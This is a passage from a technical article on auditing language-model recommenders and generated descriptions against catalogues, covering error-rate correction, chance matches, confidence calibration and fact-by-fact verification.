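A matcher that accepts every title provides no information about which titles are correct. Its sensitivity is 1 and its specificity is 0, so the denominator, J, is zero and the formula is undefined. A matcher that does only slightly better has a small J, which magnifies any error in the other numbers.

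Those numbers are always uncertain because they come from a limited set of labels. By the variance formula in Lee and colleagues, a corrected rate of 50% from token-set matching would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, even with unlimited generated titles. With the same 201 labels, the language-model matcher's margin would be about 6 points. Most of the token-set uncertainty comes from estimating specificity on 72 titles, so labelling more titles that are missing from the catalogue would reduce it.

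The margin of error can be larger than the estimate. Edwards and colleagues work through a survey in which 12 of 225 pregnant women tested positive for HIV, a rate of 5.3%. The correction lowers this to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 points. The standard error is so large mainly because the test's specificity had been measured on only 32 people.

The formula can also give impossible results. When Ravikumar applied it to the language-model matcher's verdicts on MovieLens, the corrected out-of-catalogue rates for three of the four recommenders came out below zero. The paper attributes this to having only three out-of-catalogue films from which to estimate specificity, but a single wrongly rejected film is enough to cause it. The matcher rejected one of the 40 films that the annotator found in the catalogue, which gives an estimated sensitivity of 97.5%. At that sensitivity, it should accept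 about 97.5% of titles even when every film is in the catalogue, but it accepted 98% or more for those three recommenders.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the formula to a language model's judgements about peer reviews and sets impossible values to zero. This keeps the result within range, but such a zero may just mean that the estimated error rates don't fit the data.

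The most serious difficulty is that error rates measured on one set of titles may not apply to another. The pooled token-set figures combine films, businesses and toys, and would be wrong for any one of them. The matcher accepted 27 of the 41 missing toys (66%), compared with 49% of missing titles overall. Ravikumar therefore corrected each catalogue separately. For the language-model matcher on the toys, this widened the range across the four recommenders from 49–61% to 44–65%.

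Error rates can also differ between the models being compared. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had one language model mark the biology answers of two others. The judge's J was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for the other's. In that subject, correcting both scores with the same error rates could make the better model appear worse with high confidence. Checking for this requires separate labels for each model, and 78 toys split among four recommenders are too few. Ravikumar therefore draws conclusions about the large differences between catalogues but is cautious about the small differences between models.

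### Chance matches in large catalogues

Token-set matching accepted about 76% of the toys when there were eight entries to compare, and 93.8% with the full catalogue. More entries give a title more chances to match something by accident.

Suppose that a title which isn't in the catalogue has a probability *q* of matching any one record, and that the comparisons are independent of one another. Its probability of matching at least one of *N* records is then

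1 − (1 − *q*)^*N*

With *q* at one in a million, the results for the three catalogues are:

| Catalogue | Records | Probability of at least one chance match |
|---|---|---|
| MovieLens | 62,423 | 6% |
| Yelp | 150,346 | 14% |
| Amazon toys | 890,874 | 59% |

The value of *q* and the independence of the comparisons are assumptions for illustration. They show how a rule that seems almost perfect on single pairs can fail on a large catalogue. To keep the probability at 1% for the toys, *q* would have to be about one in 89 million.

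Researchers use the same calculation for face recognition, where a system compares one face with everyone on a watchlist. *Demographic Fairness in Face Identification* (2021) points out that the calculation assumes an equal chance of a false match with every person. In practice, people from groups that are heavily represented on the list get more false matches. In a toy catalogue, an invented doll or building set might likewise get more false matches than an invented telescope, because it has thousands of similar records to match and the telescope has few. Ten listings of the same toy, however, add less risk than listings of ten different toys, because they tend to match a title together or not at all.

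A small test set can hide a matching rule's errors. In *Estimating the Performance of Entity Resolution Algorithms*, Binette, York and colleagues (2022) studied software that identifies which patents belong to the same inventor. In one experiment, only 52% of an algorithm's links were correct, but its measured precision on samples of inventors was usually close to 100%, because the samples left out most of the similarly named people who caused the false links. *Performance Bounds for Pairwise Entity Resolution* (2015) also describes a matcher that was nearly perfect on about a hundred records and lost precision as the dataset grew.

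A language model that is given only eight entries avoids most of these comparisons, however large the catalogue is. But those eight are the closest entries the search found, and a catalogue of 890,874 toys will usually contain closer lookalikes than a small one.

### Linking datasets is a different task

Published tests of entity matching often give much better scores than Ravikumar's. Huang and colleagues, for instance, built a benchmark from film titles mentioned on Reddit and film listings on Amazon, and tested six methods on it:

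| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding search (Faiss) | 60.5 | 89.8 | 72.3 |
| Word search (BM25) | 74.9 | 82.3 | 78.4 |
| Both searches combined | 74.5 | 84.5 | 79.2 |
| Embeddings with spelling measures | 86.4 | 87.0 | 86.7 |
| Language-model pipeline (ComEM) | 94.5 | 94.0 | 94.0 |
| Graph neural network (GNEM) | 95.8 | 96.8 | 96.3 |

BM25 is a standard search formula that gives more weight to rare words. ComEM is the pipeline that Wang, Chen and colleagues built. GNEM is a neural network, trained on labelled examples, that processes a title's possible matches together instead of one at a time. GNEM did best, partly because it was good at distinguishing films with similar titles but different years.

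These scores are weak evidence of how well the methods would detect invented titles. The benchmark has 47,070 pairs of a Reddit title and an Amazon listing, and each method classifies each pair as a match or a non-match. About nine in ten of the non-matching pairs are random combinations, such as *Sliders* (2018) with "Crunch: Yoga Body Sculpt". An invented title is harder to reject because a catalogue check compares it with the most similar records.

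Real matches are also far more common in the benchmark, where 820 of the 868 Reddit titles have at least one matching listing. A program that always chose a listing and never answered "no match" could get at most 94% of these titles right, compared with at most 47% of Ravikumar's toys. Huang and colleagues allow for "no match" when they define the task, but they score the methods on pairs, so the results don't show how often a method correctly finds that a title has no matching listing.

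Systems that link names in text to encyclopedia entries can be much worse at recognizing that a name has no entry than at finding the right one. In *Learn to Not Link*, Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2023) tested a widely used system on news articles. It was right about 83% of the names that had an entry and only 45% of those that had none. A version trained on examples without entries got 89% of such examples right on a new dataset, where they made up a third of the total. A matcher for catalogue checks probably also needs training on examples without entries, including invented titles. Zhu, Yu and colleagues also examined 300 names that earlier annotators had marked as having no entry and found that about 10% did have one. If annotators of generated titles make the same mistake, their labels will overstate the out-of-catalogue rate.

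Huang and colleagues also used four of the methods to link recommendations by language models to the Amazon catalogue, and the large differences between the methods almost disappeared. For GPT-4's recommendations, the share of relevant films among the first five results was 7.3% with GNEM and 7.2% with embedding search, although their F1 scores on the benchmark were 24 points apart. This measure counts only the relevant films that a method finds, so linking an invented title to an irrelevant film lowers the score only if it pushes a relevant one out of the first five.

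Results on product benchmarks need similar caution. In *When Do LLMs Actually Help?*, a simple word-overlap rule had a precision of 0.994 on pairs of listings from two shops, but token-set matching, which also compares words, had a precision of 0.542 on Ravikumar's toys. The pairs differed as well as the rules, so the gap may not be due to the rules alone. *A Critical Re-evaluation of Benchmark Datasets for (Deep) Learning-Based Matching Algorithms* (2023) concludes that most of the widely used benchmarks are unsuitable for testing complex matchers.

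Anyone running a catalogue check has to test matchers on titles from their own model and catalogue. *Entity Resolution in Practice* (2026) compared three types of matcher on six datasets, and none was best on all of them. Precision improved when the developers added fixed rules that could veto a match. For toys, the language-model matcher made most of its mistakes on pairs whose model numbers or sizes differed, so a rule might reject any such pair.

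## How often do models name items outside the catalogue?

How often models name items outside the catalogue depends much more on the catalogue than on the model. In Ravikumar's audit, four models recommended films, local businesses and toys without seeing the catalogues. The share of suggestions missing from the catalogue ranged from under 1% for one model's film suggestions to 61% for another model's toy suggestions.

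### Ten recommendations from memory

Ravikumar ran the models on 8 and 9 May 2026. For each catalogue, the audit used about 300 people with at least 30 past interactions, such as films rated or toys bought. Each model received a person's 30 most recent interactions and suggested ten more items. The models had no search tool and no special training for the task. Each model made nearly 3,000 recommendations per catalogue.

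The table shows the out-of-catalogue rates according to the language-model matcher, with 95% intervals in brackets. The last row is an estimate for all four models together, based on the titles Ravikumar labelled by hand.

| Model | MovieLens films | Yelp businesses | Amazon toys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 2.0% (1.4–2.6) | 11.6% (9.7–13.5) | 49.3% (46.7–51.8) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.6% (0.4–0.9) | 12.9% (11.0–14.9) | 53.6% (51.4–56.0) |
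| GPT-OSS 120B | 2.7% (1.9–3.6) | 38.7% (35.4–42.0) | 61.0% (58.7–63.3) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.2% (0.8–1.7) | 14.4% (12.7–16.2) | 50.6% (48.1–52.9) |
| Estimate from hand labels | 1.2% (0.6–7.2) | 11.0% (8.4–17.0) | 51.1% (41.5–60.7) |

The intervals for the individual models are narrow because they account for the choice of people but not for the matcher's mistakes. The four models average 19.4% on Yelp, above the whole range in the last row, so the matcher probably rejected many businesses that were in the dataset. The matcher also skipped about 1% of titles, which Ravikumar counted as outside the catalogue. This makes little difference to the rates for toys but could be a noticeable part of the small rates for films.

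Ravikumar did not check whether the missing items existed elsewhere, so none of these figures measures how often models invent items. The toys missing from the catalogue could be mostly inventions or mostly real products from other sellers.

Ravikumar suggests that models reproduce the titles they have memorised and make up the rest. Well-known films appear many times in any large collection of web text, whereas most toy listings seldom appear outside shopping pages. This is a hypothesis, since the audit didn't examine the models' training data. Another difference between the catalogues is that a toy's title often includes a size or a model number, which is one more detail the model can get wrong.

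### Famous items and obscure ones

If memorisation is the reason, models should also do worse on obscure items within a single catalogue. Ravikumar hid one toy from each person's history and divided the people by how popular that toy was. The share of Mistral's recommendations that were in the catalogue was 52.1% for people whose hidden toy was popular and 28.2% for people whose hidden toy was obscure. Claude's rate fell less, from 50.0% to 40.0%. But comparing these figures with the overall rates implies that the obscure-toy group held only about 6% of the people, or roughly 18.

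Niimi tested the same idea on scholarly references, using a paper's citation count as a rough measure of how often it appears in training text. GPT-4.1 suggested five papers on each of 20 computer science topics, and Niimi looked up all 100 in Google Scholar. Nineteen did not exist. The study's average scores imply that only about 17 of the other 81 references were correct in every detail.

For those 81 papers, Niimi measured how similar the generated reference was to the true one. Similarity rose with the logarithm of the citation count (correlation 0.75). Above about 1,000 citations, the model reproduced references almost word for word. Niimi puts the shift from making up details to recalling them at roughly 100 citations.

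This is good evidence that models describe famous papers more accurately, but weaker evidence that they invent fewer papers on well-known subjects, because an invented paper has no citations to count. Niimi also split all 100 references at the median of 818 citations and scored them from 0 (invented) to 2 (fully correct). The more-cited group averaged 1.25 and the less-cited group 0.73. If the 19 invented papers were counted as having zero citations, they all fell into the less-cited group, which alone would produce most of the difference.

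This problem doesn't affect the differences between topics. GPT-4.1 did better on vision transformers and diffusion models, two widely covered techniques in image processing, than on recent methods for adapting language models. But each topic had only five references, so one or two lucky answers could change its score considerably.

### Choosing from a list in the prompt

A model that invents titles because it can't remember real ones should invent fewer when the prompt lists real ones. *Beyond Utility* tested this in 2024 with models that are now several generations old. For each of 1,000 people, the prompt listed one item that the person had chosen next and 19 picked at random, and the model had to recommend items from that list.

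The study defines its hallucination rate as the share of recommended items that match nothing in the dataset:

rate = (1/|*R*|) · Σ (unmatched items in the list / *K*)

where |*R*| is the number of recommendation lists, *K* is the number of items in each, and the sum runs over all the lists. (The formula printed in the paper counts the matched items instead, which contradicts its text and results.) Titles had to be identical apart from case, spaces and special symbols. The comparison was with the whole dataset, so a real film that wasn't among the 20 candidates would still pass.

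| Model | Beauty products | Sports goods | Films | Musicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 22.9% | 12.0% | 20.2% | 4.1% |
| Qwen2 7B | 1.7% | 2.3% | 3.5% | 0.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | 3.4% | 4.6% | 2.2% | 0.1% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.9% | 0.6% | 6.6% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4o | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.3% |

Apart from Mistral 7B, most models had out-of-catalogue rates between a fraction of a per cent and a few per cent. These aren't directly comparable with Ravikumar's rates, because the models, products and matching rules differed. Still, the rates for shop products are far lower than 50%, as one would expect when the model only has to copy a title.

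The remaining failures were often copying errors. Models left out part of a title, ran several titles together, or changed a detail such as a product's capacity. A 12-ounce shampoo, for example, might be listed at 16 ounces. Truncated and merged titles are hard to trace to the original item, and a strict matching rule counts them as imaginary even when a person could guess the original product.

That may be why Claude 3 Haiku did worst on films, the easiest category in Ravikumar's audit. A model that changed the MovieLens entry "Matrix, The (1999)" to "The Matrix (1999)" would fail the test. Two other results in *Beyond Utility* fit this explanation. When the researchers replaced each unmatched film with the most similar real one, the share of people whose chosen film appeared in Claude's top five rose from 62.0% to 67.7%, so many of the unmatched films must have been recognisable versions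 of real ones. Extra training on recommendation data cut a small Llama model's out-of-catalogue rate for films from 42.5% to 0.1%, but only halved its rate for beauty products. The model may simply have learned how MovieLens writes its titles.

The amount of information about the user can also matter. In *SRBench*, Llama 3.2 almost never named an item outside the dataset when it had people's full histories, but it did so at a rate of 7.44% for beauty products when it had only five past interactions per person.

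### Could the model's confidence replace the check?

Ravikumar had each model rate its confidence in every recommendation from 0 to 100, to test whether the scores could identify doubtful titles. If they could, a system could drop the low-scoring titles with almost no extra work and would not need a catalogue check.

The models' confidence scores varied little between catalogues. Across the twelve combinations of model and catalogue, mean confidence ranged from 67 to 86, while the share of recommended items that were in the catalogue ranged from 39% to 99%. Each model stayed near its own usual level, about 73 for Claude and 85 for Mistral, for both films and toys. As a result, all four models were underconfident about films and overconfident about toys, where their confidence was 24 to 43 points too high.

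A standard measure of this mismatch is the expected calibration error. It sorts the items into bins by stated confidence, ten in this case, and takes a weighted average of the gaps:

ECE = Σ (*n_b* / *n*) · |accuracy_*b* − confidence_*b*|

Here *n_b* is the number of items in bin *b*, *n* is the total number of items, and accuracy is the share of a bin's items that are in the catalogue. An error of zero is perfect. Mistral's error was 0.588 for toys recommended to people whose hidden toy was obscure. Its in-catalogue rate was 24 points lower for these people than for the others, but its confidence was essentially the same.

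A constant error in confidence would be easy to correct. If a model gives every toy a score of 80 and half of the toys are in the catalogue, we can read 80 as 50. This correction wouldn't help filter the toys, because filtering requires those in the catalogue to score higher than those outside it.

Ravikumar's filtering experiment suggests that a model's confidence mostly doesn't reveal which items are outside the catalogue. Using a separate group of 100 people per catalogue, Ravikumar found the confidence threshold that would keep a chosen share of the in-catalogue items, from 80% to 95%, and then dropped every recommendation below it. Across 48 tests, the largest reduction in the out-of-catalogue rate was 1.65 percentage points, and the median was 0.02. For GPT-OSS on Yelp, the strictest filter lowered the rate from 38.7% to 37.0%. In 18 of the tests, filtering raised the rate. Mistral's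 rate for toys, for example, rose from 49.3% to 50.0%.

One likely reason is that the models took the question to be about something else. Asked how confident they are in a recommendation, they may rate how well it suits the person, which has little to do with whether the item is in a particular dataset. Ravikumar therefore tried a prompt that referred to the catalogue, using two of the models on Yelp:

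| Model and prompt | Mean confidence | Out-of-catalogue rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, original | 75.4 | 12.9% |
| Llama, catalogue-anchored | 85.6 | 1.5% |
| Claude, original | 67.2 | 14.4% |
| Claude, catalogue-anchored | 53.0 | 8.9% |

Llama's rate of naming items outside the catalogue fell by about 11 points, far more than with any filter. Claude's rate fell by about half as much, but its stated confidence also fell and was then 38 points too low.

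The new prompt changed the recommendations as well as the scores, so Llama's improvement doesn't show that it had become better at judging its own suggestions. It may have switched to safer names, such as large chains, which are more likely to be in the dataset but may suit the person less well. Some of the new names may also have been easier to match. Changing the prompt is still easy, and anyone running a catalogue check could try it and count how many titles still fail. They would still need the lookup to know whether the rate had fallen to 1.5% or only to 8.9%.

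### How much do newer models differ?

Developers have released several stronger models since Ravikumar's audit, and the closest recent evidence comes from scholarly references. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed one reference from each of 69 passages from biomedical papers and asked models released between March 2023 and May 2026 to supply it without web search. They searched four scholarly databases for every title and reviewed near matches by hand. This method comes closer to measuring invention than Ravikumar's audit does, although it would still count a real paper as fabricated if none of the four databases held it.

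Of the 24,518 responses, 55.4% were fabricated, compared with 35.3% for the five models released in 2026. The test may have been harder than ordinary use, because in 50 of the passages the published paper's own reference was fabricated, so there may have been no obvious right answer. For every developer with models of several sizes, the smallest model produced the fewest verifiable references. Ministral 3B fabricated 98.4% of the time.

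Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest overall fabrication rate, 10.2%, but it declined to answer 52.1% of the time, and 21.3% of the references it did supply were fabricated. The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost always answered and had a fabrication rate of 13.0%. The choice between them depends on whether refusals count as successes. Someone filling in one missing reference may prefer a refusal to a fabrication, but a shop that needs ten suggestions has to find a replacement for each one the model declines to give.

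Giving the model more time to reason can also help. *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5* (2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-5.5 suggested 20 references for each of 1,000 papers, again without any search tool. More of the references were verifiable at the higher reasoning setting.

Search can reduce fabrication further. In *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology I* (2026), only 22 of 641 references from three AI systems of mid-2025 were fabricated, though most of the others had wrong details. ChatGPT Deep Research, which searches the web before it answers, fabricated none. The 641 exclude papers that a human searcher had also found, all of which are real, so the fabricated share of everything the systems suggested would be lower.

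For models released since the summer of 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis publishes figures on how often they guess. Its benchmark has 3,000 factual questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, and models answer them in their own words. The firm's "hallucination rate" looks only at the questions that a model fails to answer correctly:

rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partial + not attempted)

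When they don't know an answer, some of the strongest models available guess more than ten times as often as others. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the results page for autumn 2026, lists Google's Gemini 4 Argon with the lowest rate, at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol.

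The rate covers only the questions a model didn't answer correctly, so a model with a rate of 59% can get fewer than 59% of all questions wrong. The firm also publishes a net score, the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, and both shares can be calculated from the two figures. Gemini 4 Carbon got about 59% of the questions right and 5% wrong. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 got 68% right and 22% wrong, so it gave wrong answers to about 69% of the questions it didn't get right. Fable answered more questions correctly, but a catalogue check would have more errors to catch in its answers.

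The tendency to guess can also change quickly between versions. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that OpenAI's rate had fallen from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. The 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra comes from a revised set of questions, so it doesn't necessarily mean the newer model guesses more.

These figures can't be used to predict how often a model will name items outside the catalogue. A model that doesn't know a fact can only guess or decline, while one recommending toys can name a famous toy instead. The figures do suggest that a shop should measure this rate again whenever it changes models, even if the new model is better in other respects.

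## How can a description be checked fact by fact?

A language model can name a real film but give the wrong director, list an actor who isn't in it, or make up a running time. To check such details, a system links the text to one catalogue record, splits the text into single claims and finds the relevant field for each claim. It then compares each claim with its field and labels the claim supported, contradicted or not covered.

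Suppose a model writes this blurb:

> David Fincher's *Se7en* (1996) is a two-hour thriller starring Brad Pitt, Morgan Freeman and Jodie Foster. You can stream it on Hulu. The gloom never lifts, and you'll love it because you enjoyed *Zodiac*.

The matcher links the blurb to a record for *Seven*, which has a full cast list but nothing in the field for streaming services.

| Claim | Field in the record | Comparison | Label |
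|---|---|---|---|
| David Fincher directed it | Director: David Fincher | Same person | Supported |
| It came out in 1996 | Year: 1995 | Exact | Contradicted |
| It lasts two hours | Running time: 127 minutes | Within 10 minutes | Supported |
| It is a thriller | Genres: crime, mystery, thriller | On the list | Supported |
| It stars Pitt, Freeman and Foster | Full cast, without Foster | Overlap: 2 of 3 names | Pitt and Freeman supported, Foster contradicted |
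| It is on Hulu | Streaming services: blank | None possible | Not covered |
| The gloom never lifts | No field | None possible | Not covered |
| You'll love it because you enjoyed *Zodiac* | No field | None possible | Not covered |

The system can now correct the year and delete the mention of Jodie Foster. It should probably delete the claim about Hulu too, since a viewer may act on it, but it can keep the remark about gloom.

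The description has to be linked to the right film's record, because most true claims will fail when checked against the wrong one. But a matcher that required the exact year would reject the whole description if one digit of the year were wrong.

Software can split text into claims fairly reliably. In *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation*, Luo, Gong and colleagues (2026) extracted claims from reports on companies' finances and checked 500 of them by hand. Of these, 96% had the right boundaries and 91% had the right type. The type determines how the system looks for evidence.

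### How strict should the comparison be?

*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) tests a system that writes property advertisements. The test requires the number of bathrooms to be exactly right, for example, but allows the address to be approximate. The system's advertisements were mostly faithful to the listings, and human estate agents' descriptions contained more errors. Some of those errors were only vague wording, though, and the paper expresses doubt that vagueness counts as hallucination.

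A year needs to match the catalogue exactly. *Hallucinations* (2026), a guide from Gracenote, which sells film and television data, warns that models often give release years that are off by one, and a tolerance of one year would let those errors through.

Running times need some tolerance, because people round them. But the guide also says that models tend to guess standard lengths, such as 90 or 120 minutes. With a tolerance of ten minutes, a guess of 120 passes for every film between 110 and 130 minutes long. One solution is to allow ten minutes for "two hours" and only one or two for "120 minutes".

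For casts, the useful measure is the share of named actors who are in the record:

overlap = |*G* ∩ *R*| / |*G*|

where *G* is the set of actors in the generated text and *R* is the set in the record. Dividing by the number of actors in the text means that a blurb loses nothing by leaving out the rest of the cast. The overlap is a summary, though, and a system that repairs text still needs a verdict on each name.

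### What does a blank field mean?

If we read the blank streaming field under the closed-world assumption, anything missing from the record is false, so the film isn't on Hulu, whereas under the open-world assumption we don't know whether it is.

The right reading depends on how complete the field is supposed to be. A shop's stock list should contain everything on sale there, so the closed-world reading suits it. A list of a film's five leading actors leaves out the rest of the cast, so if the record for *Seven* had only such a list, the claim about Jodie Foster would count as "not covered" rather than "contradicted".

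Language models sometimes confuse the two readings. *SynthAVE* (2026) describes a panel of models that judged generated product attributes against the product's text. One generated value was "no alarm" for a wall clock. The text didn't mention an alarm, so the panel should have answered "unknown", but it answered "correct". The guess may well be true, since most wall clocks have no alarm. But if a shop stores it in the catalogue, later checks will use it as an established fact.

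A model can also wrongly state that information is missing. Luo and colleagues found that 132 of the 402 contradicted claims in reports by OpenAI's Codex were false statements that a company hadn't disclosed a figure. One report on Home Depot said three times that the growth in comparable sales was "not disclosed", although the earnings release gave it as 0.8%. To check such a claim, the system has to search everything the company published, because a figure missing from one table may appear elsewhere.

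The choice between a closed-world and an open-world reading can greatly change an error rate. *LLMPEDIA* (2026) checked 20,092 claims from encyclopedia articles that language models had written about 2,010 subjects. As the subjects became more obscure, the share of claims that the evidence confirmed fell from 94% to 56%, while the share it contradicted stayed under 2%. For the most obscure subjects, the error rate would therefore be 44% if every unconfirmed claim counts as an error (closed-world), and under 2% if only contradicted claims do (open-world).

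*LLMPEDIA* concludes that the model doesn't state more falsehoods about obscure subjects, and that outside evidence doesn't cover them. The figures don't establish this, because an unverifiable claim may be false. In Niimi's experiment with scholarly references, details got worse as papers became less cited, which suggests that many of the unverifiable claims are false. It is safer to report the share of claims that the evidence contradicts separately from the share it doesn't cover.

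### Why plot, tone and quality are hard to check

Some claims have no field at all. Theologitis, Dammu and colleagues (2026), in *ClaimDB*, built a test of 53,368 claims about 80 databases, and for 23,984 of them the database can't settle the question. These claims are of three kinds, which the paper illustrates with a database of Californian schools:

- A claim can be about something the database doesn't record, such as whether most families in a town teach their children at home.
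- A claim can be subjective, such as which town has the "most nurturing" schools.
- A claim can be about an imagined situation, such as how enrolment would have changed if a new school had opened.

Most claims about a film's plot are of the first kind, and claims about tone and quality are of the second. The reason for a recommendation is usually a prediction of what one viewer will enjoy, and a film database has no records of that.

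Such claims are also a problem for language models acting as checkers. More than half of the 30 models that Theologitis and colleagues tested scored below 55%, and the models were poor at abstaining when the data gave no answer. The test is much harder than checking a blurb because its claims involve calculations over millions of records, but failure to abstain could affect simple checks too. A system can reduce this risk by using a fixed list of fields and asking the model for a verdict only when a claim belongs to one of them.

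A company can make some of these claims checkable by defining their terms. For example, it could define "acclaimed" as having an average user rating above 7.5, though the check would then cover user votes rather than quality.

The reason for a recommendation often also contains a checkable fact. The viewer's history shows whether they watched *Zodiac* and perhaps how they rated it. The catalogue shows that Fincher directed both *Zodiac* and *Se7en*, but neither source shows that the viewer will love *Se7en*.

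### Films with similar names

In June 2026, Gracenote, which belongs to the audience-measurement company Nielsen, published *Ungrounded LLM fabricates every detail*, a test of how accurately a language model reproduces facts about films and television from its training. The test covered 2,600 popular titles in 13 countries. The model got every measured detail wrong for 506 of them, or 19.5%. For the top 100 American films, the lead actor given by the model matched Gracenote's data 53% of the time.

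PPC Land (2026) adds from the full report that the model was Claude Sonnet 4.0, answering from memory, and that the details checked were title, description, actors, genres, release year and running time. Actors matched least often in the Netherlands (34%) and most often in South Korea (71%). Genres matched more often (73% to 86%), as expected when there are only a few common genres to choose from. Six weeks earlier, Gracenote had rated the risk of wrong actors as "low" in its own guide.

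In some of the failures, the model gave details of a different work with the same or a similar title. Asked about *Heel*, a 2025 thriller, it gave the right title and year but took the description, genre and all three actors it named from *Heels*, a television drama that ran from 2021 to 2023. For *Trucker*, a 2024 horror-thriller, it gave the plot, cast, genre and running time of a 2008 film with the same name.

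A title check would pass both answers, since the films exist and the years are right. A check of each field would find the errors, but correcting them one at a time could leave a description of the other film. The system should instead check whether most details other than the title and year match a different record. If they do, it should discard the answer and write a new one from the record that matches the title and year.

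The pattern can also cause matching errors. A matcher that gives a lot of weight to the cast might link the answer about *Heel* to *Heels*, then wrongly change the title and year to match. The user's question is better evidence of the intended film than anything the model wrote.

Averaging over the fields can make such answers look better than they are. Gracenote's *Why ungrounded large language models can't fix content discovery* (2026) reports a composite accuracy score that combines how many attributes matched the company's data with an assessment of factual accuracy. The *Heel* answer got 50% on the composite but only 10% for factual accuracy. Its title and year were correct, but that would show little about its accuracy if the question had already supplied them.

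The model named the right lead actor 53% of the time. The other 47% includes wrong names and cases where the model declined to answer, as with *GOAT*, an animated film from 2026. Refusals may also explain why 37% of the American answers were in the lowest quality band when only 21.5% were wrong in every detail.

Error rates also depend on the model's age. Claude Sonnet 4.0 came out in May 2025, so its training data couldn't have covered films from 2026. The error rates for those titles reached 96% in South Korea and 95% in the Netherlands. A newer model's training data would cover more of the films on the list, but the same problem would occur with next month's releases.

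Episodes are even harder to describe accurately than films and series. Gracenote's *Can AI find the right TV episode?* (2026) describes a test of 1,300 episodes that the company identified by series, season and episode number. The model had no information about 604 of them. For the top American episodes, 27% of the descriptions were accurate on average, against 69% for the top American films and series. The model often described a different episode of the right series, so a check has to link the text to the episode's own record.

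Gracenote recommends connecting models to its data, a service it sells, and it used the same data to decide which answers were correct. Any error in that data would count against a model that answered correctly, but not against one that read the faulty record. The company has a further stake because it has sued an AI developer for allegedly training on its data without a licence, as The Desk's *Gracenote* (2026) reports. The examples are still reliable because anyone can check who is in *Heel*, but the percentages need to be reproduced by someone who uses a different database and has no product to sell.

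### Checking product descriptions

A shop's catalogue usually has fields for price and stock, but may not have one for whether a lamp is suitable for a nursery. Shah and Sáez de Ocáriz Borde (2026), in *Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification*, tested eight shopping assistants on a catalogue of 10,000 products. They had a model extract the concrete claims from each reply and sort them into three types. A program checked claims about actions, such as adding an item to the cart, against the log of the assistant's actions, and checked numbers against the catalogue and the cart. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, checked claims about product attributes against the product's catalogue row.

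| Assistant | Wrong numbers | Unsupported attributes | Actions that never happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B | 2.9% | 25.2% | 15.8% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.3% | 23.6% | 6.0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 4.5% | 6.3% | 8.1% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.1% | 5.6% | 7.6% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 4.2% | 5.0% | 5.0% |

The first two assistants made up attributes about four times as often as the others, but their numbers were about as accurate. A shop that checked only prices and stock would have seen little difference between the five assistants.

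The judge labelled each attribute claim supported, embellished, contradicted or ungrounded. The attribute figures depend on a closed-world reading, in which a claim that the catalogue row doesn't back up counts as ungrounded even if it is true of the product. The judge's accuracy is unknown, because nobody compared its verdicts with human labels. When GPT-5.4 rescored 300 of the conversations, its overall accuracy scores were about 5 percentage points lower, a gap as large as some of the error rates in the table.

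Assistants can invent attributes even when the full record is available. *Shopping Companion* (2026) analysed 69 shopping tasks that GPT-5 had failed. In 27 of them, the main error was stating a feature, such as "ultrasonic" or "pet-safe", without confirmation in the product's record. The model had usually inferred the feature from the product's title alone.

Checking a description against a table is reliable only if the table is accurate. Singh (2025) illustrates this in *A Multimodal, Multitask System for Generating E-Commerce Text Listings from Images*, with a system that predicts attributes such as neckline and fabric from a photograph of a garment and writes a description. When the prompt included the predicted attributes, the share of descriptions that contradicted them fell from 12.7% to about 7%.

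But the system predicted the attributes poorly, with an F1 of about 0.34. If it mistakes polyester for cotton and then writes "cotton", the description passes. Singh acknowledges that the measure shows only whether the system is consistent with itself. A shop would have to compare the text with the manufacturer's data instead.

### Small error rates in long texts

A low error rate per claim can still leave many texts with a mistake. Luo and colleagues had four AI systems write 1,440 reports on companies' finances, each from a fixed set of official documents, and checked 77,272 claims against those documents. Depending on the system, 1.2% to 1.8% of claims contradicted the documents, but 37% to 41% of reports contained at least one such claim.

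If errors are independent, the formula for chance matches in a large catalogue can also be used to calculate the chance that a text contains at least one error. If 1.3% of claims are wrong, a blurb with eight claims would contain an error about one time in ten, and a report with 50 claims about half the time.

Real errors cluster in some reports, so the formula can be far off. Codex had the highest error rate, 1.77%, and averaged 63 claims per report. The formula predicts that 68% of its reports would contain an error, but only 37% did, the lowest share of the four systems. Its faulty reports averaged three errors each, twice as many as those of the other systems. Someone choosing a system would want to know both the error rate and the share of reports with errors.

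False alarms were fairly rare. People reviewed 200 of the claims marked as contradicted and agreed with the check on 188. The check probably also missed some errors, but the paper doesn't report how many. It describes an audit of claims that had passed, but has placeholders where the results should be.

### Comparing statistics with a public database

Statistics are harder to map to fields than film credits are, because a database may have thousands of variables about employment alone. Google's DataGemma project was an early attempt at mapping them. In *Knowing When to Ask*, Radhakrishnan, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained two small models to write a question next to each statistic they generated, naming the quantity, the place and usually the date. A program turned the question into a query to Data Commons, Google's collection of public statistics, and displayed the result beside the model's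 number.

| | Model with 7 billion parameters | Model with 27 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Statistics compared | 366 | 114 |
| Model's own number correct | 4.9% | 16.7% |
| Data Commons number correct | 57.7% | 58.8% |
| Both wrong | 32.5% | 27.2% |

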